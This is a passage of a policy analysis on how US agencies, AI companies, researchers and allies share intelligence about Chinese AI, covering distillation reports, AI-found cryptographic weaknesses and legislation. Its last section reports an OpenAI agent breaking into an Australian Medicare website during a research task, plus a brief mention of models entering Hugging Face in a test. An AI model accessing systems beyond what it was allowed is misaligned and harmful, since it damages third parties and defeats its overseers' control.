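| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Threats and vulnerabilities | Members' agreement, with antitrust doubt over distillation | Little exchange about distillation by April 2026 |
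| Section 701 pilot | AI suppliers to the agencies or the Pentagon | Intelligence to firms, threat reports from them | Exemption from public disclosure | None, because it is not law |

Agencies control what goes into the first three, so these suit warnings based on secret information. The Forum is better for details that are useful for only a few hours, such as the addresses of a new account network, because no official has to clear them. Section 701 is the only one designed to carry classified intelligence to a group of competing developers, so it is more surprising that it doesn't mention antitrust.

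### Whose interests the sharing serves

A company that gives evidence to the government can influence an official finding against its competitor. If the agencies publish the finding without saying where the evidence came from, as they did in September, the company can cite the finding as independent confirmation.

The Model Theft Act would make this problem worse, because confidential reports from American companies could contribute to sanctions on Chinese ones. It would be sensible to give the accused companies the right Hesai won against the Pentagon, to see and answer unclassified evidence first. The agencies could also state which findings rest on company reports alone. This would do them little harm, since the companies have usually publicised the accusations themselves.

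Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai see the sharing as part of a campaign by government and industry to escalate a technical dispute into technology controls, out of "deeper U.S. unease over China's AI advances". This fairly describes some of the politics, but it doesn't address the evidence about thousands of coordinated accounts.

Sharing can also favour large companies at home. On 3 December, SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic met the administration's AI task force to discuss the accord they had signed with the White House. The milestones they agreed concerned audits, board committees and internal controls, not threat reports, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). But companies with regular access to senior officials are likely to hear of threats first. The Senate bill would forbid the NSA to choose participants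 in a way that gives any of them a competitive advantage. Even so, a small developer outside the programme, with weaker security and no cleared staff, would probably be at a disadvantage.

### The cryptographic weaknesses

The largest known case of companies warning the government began in private in the summer of 2026. Anthropic, OpenAI and, to a lesser extent, Google told the NSA and CAISI that their models were progressing faster than expected on mathematics that could help to break encryption, according to VandeHei (2026), in *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI*. The secret held for months, and then most of it came out within a week:

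| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 30 November | Anthropic publishes a separate, theoretical attack on newer encryption standards designed to resist quantum computers |
| 2 December | The NSA urges a faster move to the newer standards, citing private disclosures by AI companies. On the same day the NSA, CISA and the White House cyber office say there is no "immediate and widespread threat" |
| 3 December | Britain's National Cyber Security Centre confirms that the discovery is new, valid and separate from Anthropic's published research |
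| 5 December | Anthropic and OpenAI issue a joint statement, and the White House circulates it |

In the joint statement, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said that while testing unreleased models, they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said they had told the government "promptly" and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They did not name the algorithms.

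None of the legal obstacles that slow reports about distillation had much force here. The findings contained no customers' messages or competitors' secrets, and reporting them did not mean admitting a breach. Because the NSA was the single recipient, it could compare the companies' findings without their having to show each other their methods. If the findings overlapped, it would have learned that a third developer, perhaps a Chinese one, could probably find the same thing.

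The public warnings went less well. *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026) described a chaotic week in which even cybersecurity experts struggled to judge the threat, and Bitcoin's price plunged. Much of the confusion arose because the warnings left out the algorithms. Anthropic had published its unrelated research two days before the NSA's warning, so readers could not tell whether the two were connected. Vague wording protected the discovery, as it protects an intelligence source, but it left people unable to check their own systems.

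Even Britain's cyber agency, the NCSC, could say little about the discovery. Its chief technology officer, Ollie Whitehouse, said the agency had learned of it from its American partner through classified channels, and that questions about who made it were "for NSA" (Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*). In the NCSC's public statement, its chief executive then repeated its existing advice to complete the most urgent changes by the start of 2031. Anthropic and OpenAI plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027. Britain may have judged the threat less urgent, or it may have been giving advice that ordinary organisations could follow.

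Another drawback of telling the NSA about a weakness is that the agency breaks foreign codes as well as protecting American ones, so it might want some weaknesses to stay secret. In 1974 IBM researchers working on an encryption standard discovered a powerful way of attacking ciphers, and kept it secret after discussions with the NSA. Academics rediscovered and published the method about 16 years later. The government now has a formal process for deciding whether to disclose a flaw or keep it for its own use. Section 710 of the Senate's intelligence bill would require the NSA's director, whose agency has a stake in the outcome, to examine whether that process works for AI vulnerabilities.

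This time the NSA pressed for a rapid public response. But VandeHei also reports that the administration asked the companies to pause the work, partly because it feared China would steal it, and that it is unclear whether all of them did. According to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026), the New York Times reported a similar request to Anthropic and OpenAI. The NSA did not immediately respond to AFP's questions. The companies endorsed a cryptographer's argument that slowing legitimate research would not stop adversaries from making the same discoveries. AFP took this as a sign that they were continuing the work.

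VandeHei compares the arrangement to "a secret regulatory regime". A pause may have been a reasonable request, but a company that expects to be asked to stop after it reports a discovery has a reason to delay its next report. Anthropic and OpenAI are withholding the exact dates of their discoveries, so outsiders cannot check how promptly they reported them.

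## Sharing with researchers and allied governments

Much of what the public knows about Chinese AI comes from universities, think tanks and small research groups, such as CSET and Epoch AI. Many of their researchers read Chinese or understand machine learning, skills the agencies are short of, and they publish data that others can check.

Few outside researchers have security clearances, and hardly any know which questions the agencies most want answered. A researcher might spend six months counting chips in Inner Mongolia when an agency already has the figure, and no official could say so. An analyst who asks a hardware specialist why a firm in Hangzhou would order a certain networking part reveals that the agency knows about the order.

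### How outsiders contribute

Analysts usually just read what outsiders publish. This needs no contract, but the researchers learn nothing in return. In contrast, the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency's Tearline project gave university and think-tank teams commercial satellite images and published their studies.

Federally funded research and development centres are non-profit or university bodies that work for the government under long contracts. RAND, which ran the exercises on a Chinese AGI programme, operates several. Staff at these centres can hold clearances and see secret material, but the sponsoring agency usually reviews what they publish.

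Agencies can also borrow people. Under a 1970 law, a professor can work in a government post for up to two years, with a possible extension, and then return to the university.

The best-known advisory panel is JASON, a group of mostly academic scientists with clearances who have studied technical problems for the government since 1960. In a January 2017 report to the Pentagon on AI, JASON described AGI as a small research area with more visibility than its success justified. Five months later, researchers at Google introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. JASON's view was common at the time, but even expert advice on AI can quickly become outdated.

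### A case in which outsiders changed the official view

The clearest example concerns nuclear tests. A 1974 treaty limited American and Soviet underground tests to 150 kilotons, and in the 1980s the Reagan administration said Moscow had probably exceeded the limit. US agencies estimated the yield of each explosion from its seismic waves, using a formula based largely on tests in Nevada.

Academic seismologists, including Lynn Sykes of Columbia University, argued that the formula allowed too little for Soviet geology. The rock beneath the main Soviet test site carried seismic waves better, so an explosion there looked bigger than the same explosion in Nevada. Seismic magnitude rises by only about 0.75 for each tenfold increase in yield, so overstating the magnitude by 0.1 overstates the yield by about 36 percent. In 1986 the CIA changed its method and lowered its estimates by roughly a fifth.

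The seismologists had some advantages that people who study Chinese AI lack. Instruments around the world had recorded the same explosions, so anyone could check the argument, and some of the critics sat on the government's panels.

No comparable case seems to be public for Chinese AI. SemiAnalysis had written about DeepSeek before 2025, but senior officials said they were surprised. The nearest example is from September 2023, when TechInsights, a Canadian firm, took apart a new Huawei phone and found a 7-nanometre processor that the Chinese company SMIC had made despite US export controls. The White House said it needed more information about the chip, and ODNI's next threat assessment discussed China's 7-nanometre production. Outsiders can't tell whether the discovery changed the agencies' view or only what they were willing to say in public.

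### Why analysts don't just pick up the phone

US policy has encouraged analysts to consult outside experts since 2008. But according to the opinion piece on DeepSeek in The Cipher Brief, analysts face "onerous bureaucratic hurdles" before they can contact counterparts in American industry, because the agencies treat such contact as "foreign intelligence collection". The piece argues for looser rules and regular, mostly unclassified conversations.

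The rules exist because the CIA has used academics secretly. In 1976 a Senate investigation known as the Church Committee reported that the agency was using several hundred American academics this way, some of them to make introductions. The rules still look excessive for a question about a published paper. A sensible compromise would let analysts discuss published work freely if they say who employs them, and keep the full review for questions about a named colleague or an unpublished project.

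Researchers also have reasons to avoid close ties with intelligence agencies. In 1985 it emerged that Nadav Safran, the director of Harvard's Middle East centre, had accepted CIA money for a book and a conference. Several participants withdrew from the conference, and Safran resigned as director.

People who study China can face detention there. China detained Michael Kovrig, a Canadian analyst at the International Crisis Group, in December 2018 and held him for almost three years on spying charges. The case was widely seen as retaliation because Canada had just arrested a Huawei executive, but a researcher who had taken agency money would be easier to accuse of spying. In 2021 China also imposed sanctions on MERICS, a Berlin institute that studies the country. A scholar who wants to interview engineers in Hangzhou has good reason to refuse even an unclassified agency contract.

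### Section 604 and foreign money

Section 604 of the Senate's intelligence bill for fiscal year 2027 would bar the Director of National Intelligence from using the account that funds the director's office to support "analytic collaboration" with any charity or think tank that has received, or expects to receive, money or in-kind help from a foreign government. Support from the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, would not count. A second clause covers research and advocacy groups supported by any of six governments, including those of China and Russia, or by bodies linked to their militaries or intelligence services.

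The worry is reasonable, since a foreign government that pays for research may also shape it. But the U.S. congressional bill is very broad, with no minimum amount or time limit. A think tank that accepted a small Japanese grant for a fisheries conference in 2005 could not take ODNI's money to study Chinese chips.

Even RAND might have a problem, because its European arm counts national governments among its clients, according to *Europe and the geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025). Lawyers would have to decide whether a fee for a study is "financial support". The exception also fits the subject poorly, because it covers New Zealand but not Japan or the Netherlands, which make much of the equipment that chip factories need.

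Section 604 would not change the other agencies' budgets, so the CIA could still pay the same researchers. The National Intelligence Council would probably be affected most, because the bill also amends its authority to hire outside experts. The council could pay fewer people to help with its work on AI, while Section 709 would add to that work by making it responsible for assessing the risks of AI export licences and of any AI agreement the United States wants to join with a foreign government.

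Disclosing who funds a source would be a milder remedy. Section 603 would already require analysts to describe the credibility of their sources, and those descriptions could include the funding.

### Fellowships and a test-bed

Section 605 of the bill would also create a fellowship for staff of the CIA, NSA, DIA, National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency and National Reconnaissance Office, which builds and runs spy satellites. Each agency would choose two people a year to spend a year at an outside organisation with experience of "cutting-edge technology". Afterwards, they would have to serve for two years or repay the cost.

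Ten fellows a year is a small number, but an analyst who had spent a year watching training runs might have caught the wrong dates in the September advisory on distillation. The scheme carries some risk of bias. The bill would stop a returning fellow from improperly using inside knowledge of government purchases to help the host, but it has no comparable rule for an analyst who comes back from OpenAI and has to judge OpenAI's complaints about DeepSeek.

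Section 704 would have the NSA's Artificial Intelligence Security Center open a subsidised test-bed to company and university researchers. They could study the security of AI systems, including unreleased models if the developers agreed. The NSA, which normally publishes little, could restrict publication only to protect classified information or a developer's proprietary information.

The test-bed is mainly for making American models safer, although researchers could presumably use it to examine Chinese open-weight models too. The bill's text also looks outdated, since it would have the center use computing resources provided under an executive order that President Trump revoked in January 2025, though the main program for academics continued after that.

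A smaller provision, Section 606, would put a counterintelligence office in the Commerce Department. The office could set up ways for the department's experts, including those without clearances, to share their knowledge with the intelligence agencies. That could help CAISI's testers reach intelligence analysts, but the Director of National Intelligence would have until January 2028 to try to establish the office. Another, Section 303, would repeal the legal basis for the intelligence community's Foreign Languages Program. The Senate Intelligence Committee lists it among several offices and programmes to abolish, but gives no reason. Repeal may change little if agencies train their linguists in other ways, but it is an odd choice when so few analysts can read Chinese technical papers.

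### What the Five Eyes say about AI

The Five Eyes partnership grew out of a 1946 agreement between Britain and the United States to share intercepted communications. Members exchange much of their signals intelligence, but an agency normally needs a partner's permission to pass on that partner's reports. If the NSA told GCHQ about a Chinese developer's next model, GCHQ would normally have to ask the NSA before telling UK AISI, which is part of a civilian ministry.

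Any joint assessments of Chinese developers remain secret. In public, the partners mostly talk about defence. In the first half of 2026 they warned that AI capable of crippling governments and businesses was close, saying "The timeline is not years, it is months," according to Axios' *Kimi K3 shocked the world. These other AI models could be next*. Cyber Daily reported that such warnings came with advice to cut unnecessary access to systems, install security updates faster and deal with outdated software. RIMPA (2026), an Australian association for records managers, summarised the message as a reason for company boards to take charge of cyber risk. These warnings and advice gave no information about how good Moonshot's models were.

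Only the NSA, CISA and FBI signed the September advisory on distillation. American warnings about Chinese hackers often carry allies' names too, and agencies from 13 countries backed one in August 2025. Washington may not have asked its allies to sign the distillation advisory, or may not have wanted to wait for them. The allies may also have been asked and disagreed with part of it.

### Testing together

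Britain and the United States cooperate more openly on testing. Their institutes signed an agreement in April 2024, and in July 2026 UK AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment of Kimi K3's hacking ability. They ran the same tests and combined the scores using CAISI's existing method, so the two governments could discuss policy without first disputing the test.

The drawback of a joint test is that it gives only one estimate, so both governments will share any mistake in the method. When the institutes tested GLM-5.2 separately, their roughly similar estimates of its lag in cybersecurity were reassuring because they had used different tests. With more time, it would be better for each institute to test a model alone and compare results before publishing.

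An allied institute may also find the method hard to copy, because the testers ran American models with their misuse safeguards switched off, which requires the companies' cooperation. Without that cooperation, a government could test the Chinese model in full but would have no fair American score for comparison.

### Telling allies about distillation

On 24 April 2026, the day after the White House memorandum on distillation, the State Department instructed its diplomats around the world to raise distillation with foreign governments. Reuters saw the cable, and Dawn published the Reuters report as *US State Department orders global warning about alleged AI theft by DeepSeek* (2026). The cable named DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax. Its stated purpose was to warn of the risks of using models distilled from American ones and to prepare for possible "follow-up and outreach by the US government".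 A separate message went to Beijing.

The passages that Reuters quoted make three claims about distilled models, and the evidence for them varies:

- They seem to match the originals on selected benchmarks but do not have the same full performance. CAISI's tests of V4 that spring supported this for one Chinese model, although they could not show that distillation was the reason.
- The campaigns deliberately remove security protections. Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop it from attempting hacking tasks, but GLM-5.2 refused most openly malicious requests, so this is not true of every Chinese model to the same degree.
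- The campaigns undo mechanisms that keep models "ideologically neutral and truth-seeking". CAISI has found Chinese models repeating Communist Party positions, but Chinese law requires this of public chatbots whether or not anyone distilled them.

The warning also had a commercial side, since a ministry that avoids DeepSeek may buy from an American company instead. Researchers at Fudan University argue that Washington was extending "its domestic policy agenda into diplomatic action abroad". The timing fits that description, but foreign governments still have good reasons to want to know how a model was made before they rely on it.

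Many Western and some Asian governments had already banned officials from using DeepSeek, and according to Dawn they cited data privacy. They were worried about what happens to their own citizens' and officials' information, which they can judge from DeepSeek's privacy policy. Washington complained about what DeepSeek had taken from American companies, and allies have to rely on evidence held by those companies and the US government to judge that. This is the clearest public difference between American and allied judgments of Chinese AI, but it is a difference of emphasis, and a government could easily accept both complaints.

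### How much Europe depends on American assessments

Negele and colleagues found in 2025 that European policymakers often relied on outside sources because Europe had no leading frontier developers, which made technical claims harder to assess. The exception was Britain, where UK AISI started with £100 million and has a "strategic awareness" team that tracks warning signs and briefs officials. The European Union's AI Office started with €46 million, less than half as much, and has no mandate for defence or national security, which member states still handle. France had a group of institutes that could work on national security, but Germany had no equivalent.

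Their own sources show how heavy this reliance is. They cited Recorded Future, an American company, for the claim that Chinese models trailed American ones by three to six months. Most of their other comparisons between the two countries came from Stanford University, Epoch AI and Artificial Analysis. If a European minister read that claim and then heard the same figure from an American diplomat, the diplomat's figure would sound like confirmation, although both could be repeating one estimate from May 2025.

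Secret assessments may depend less on Washington. European services collect their own intelligence, and in 2023 the Dutch civilian service called China the greatest threat to the country's economic security. ASML, the only maker of the most advanced chip-printing machines, is Dutch, so Dutch officials are well placed to know which Chinese factories have its older machines, and therefore how many AI chips China could make. Malaysia's customs service has evidence about smuggling that Washington cannot easily collect.

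Usher and colleagues recommended in 2024 that the United States replace its "hub-and-spoke" system, in which allies deal mainly with Washington, with networks where allies also share with each other. Their advisers included former heads of GCHQ and MI6. The idea suits AI because knowledge of it is spread over many countries. Section 619 of the Senate bill would move towards such networks by instructing the Director of National Intelligence to work with the Five Eyes on better cooperation with Indo-Pacific partners.

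Allies that depend on American intelligence can also lose it. In March 2025 Washington suspended intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week during a dispute over peace talks. Section 621 would require the Director to tell Congress about any such restriction affecting Ukraine, Israel, Taiwan or other countries the president names. An ally that openly disagreed with Washington about DeepSeek might reasonably fear the same treatment. The risk for Washington is mostly that a partner will leak the intelligence it receives.

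### When the foreign developer is American

For most countries, every leading AI developer is foreign, including the American ones. In 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government website that publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI had asked the agent, an internal version without the usual safeguards, to research medical spending. After failing to get unpublished data from another government body, the agent got into the Medicare website and retrieved public and non-public files.

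Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructed the events from almost 100 pages of emails and messages released in parliament. The table adds two dates from Australian Signals Directorate (2026), the country's signals intelligence agency, and Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency*:

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent breaks into the portal (18 June in the United States) |
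| 24 July | The signals agency comments publicly on a different OpenAI incident, in which models got into the Hugging Face website during a test |
| 12 August | OpenAI's security team has recorded the Medicare breach by this date, after reviewing billions of agent runs |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails a public inbox for security tips at Services Australia, which runs Medicare |
| 11 September | Staff find the email in a daily check |
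| 15 September | Services Australia confirms the weakness and reports it to the signals agency's cyber centre |
| 19 September | The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute learn of it |

Australia's signals agency was therefore discussing one OpenAI incident five weeks after another had hit an Australian government site. OpenAI apparently had not yet noticed the incident at the government site, so nobody had withheld news of it from the agency at that point.

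The direct harm was small. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reported that OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. But Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, that the incident was unacceptable. He ordered a review that would also examine why the government's own systems had missed the breach.

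None of the usual ways of assessing a foreign developer would have helped. OpenAI did not intend the breach, so intercepting its executives' messages in June would have revealed nothing. The Five Eyes countries also have a convention of not spying on each other's citizens. The Australian government's best source was OpenAI, and it is not clear whether any US agency knew about the breach before the Australians did.

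In November the government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. AI companies will have to report immediately when their models go rogue and open them to evaluation, according to CNA's *Australia tightens AI oversight rules after OpenAI agent breached government website*. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* adds that a new regulator could impose large penalties on companies that do not notify the government quickly, and that the AI Safety Institute would test models. The government has not published the full review, and Albanese suggested that national security was the reason.

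Of the 84 days between the breach and OpenAI's email, about 55 passed before OpenAI recorded the breach. A reporting duty could have removed most of the remaining 29, but shortening the first 55 would require Australia to detect such intrusions itself or OpenAI to review its agents' activity sooner. After the email arrived, the government took nine days to get the news to the prime minister's office. Tom's Hardware reported that the minister for the public service, Katy Gallagher, admitted the government could manage the inbox better.
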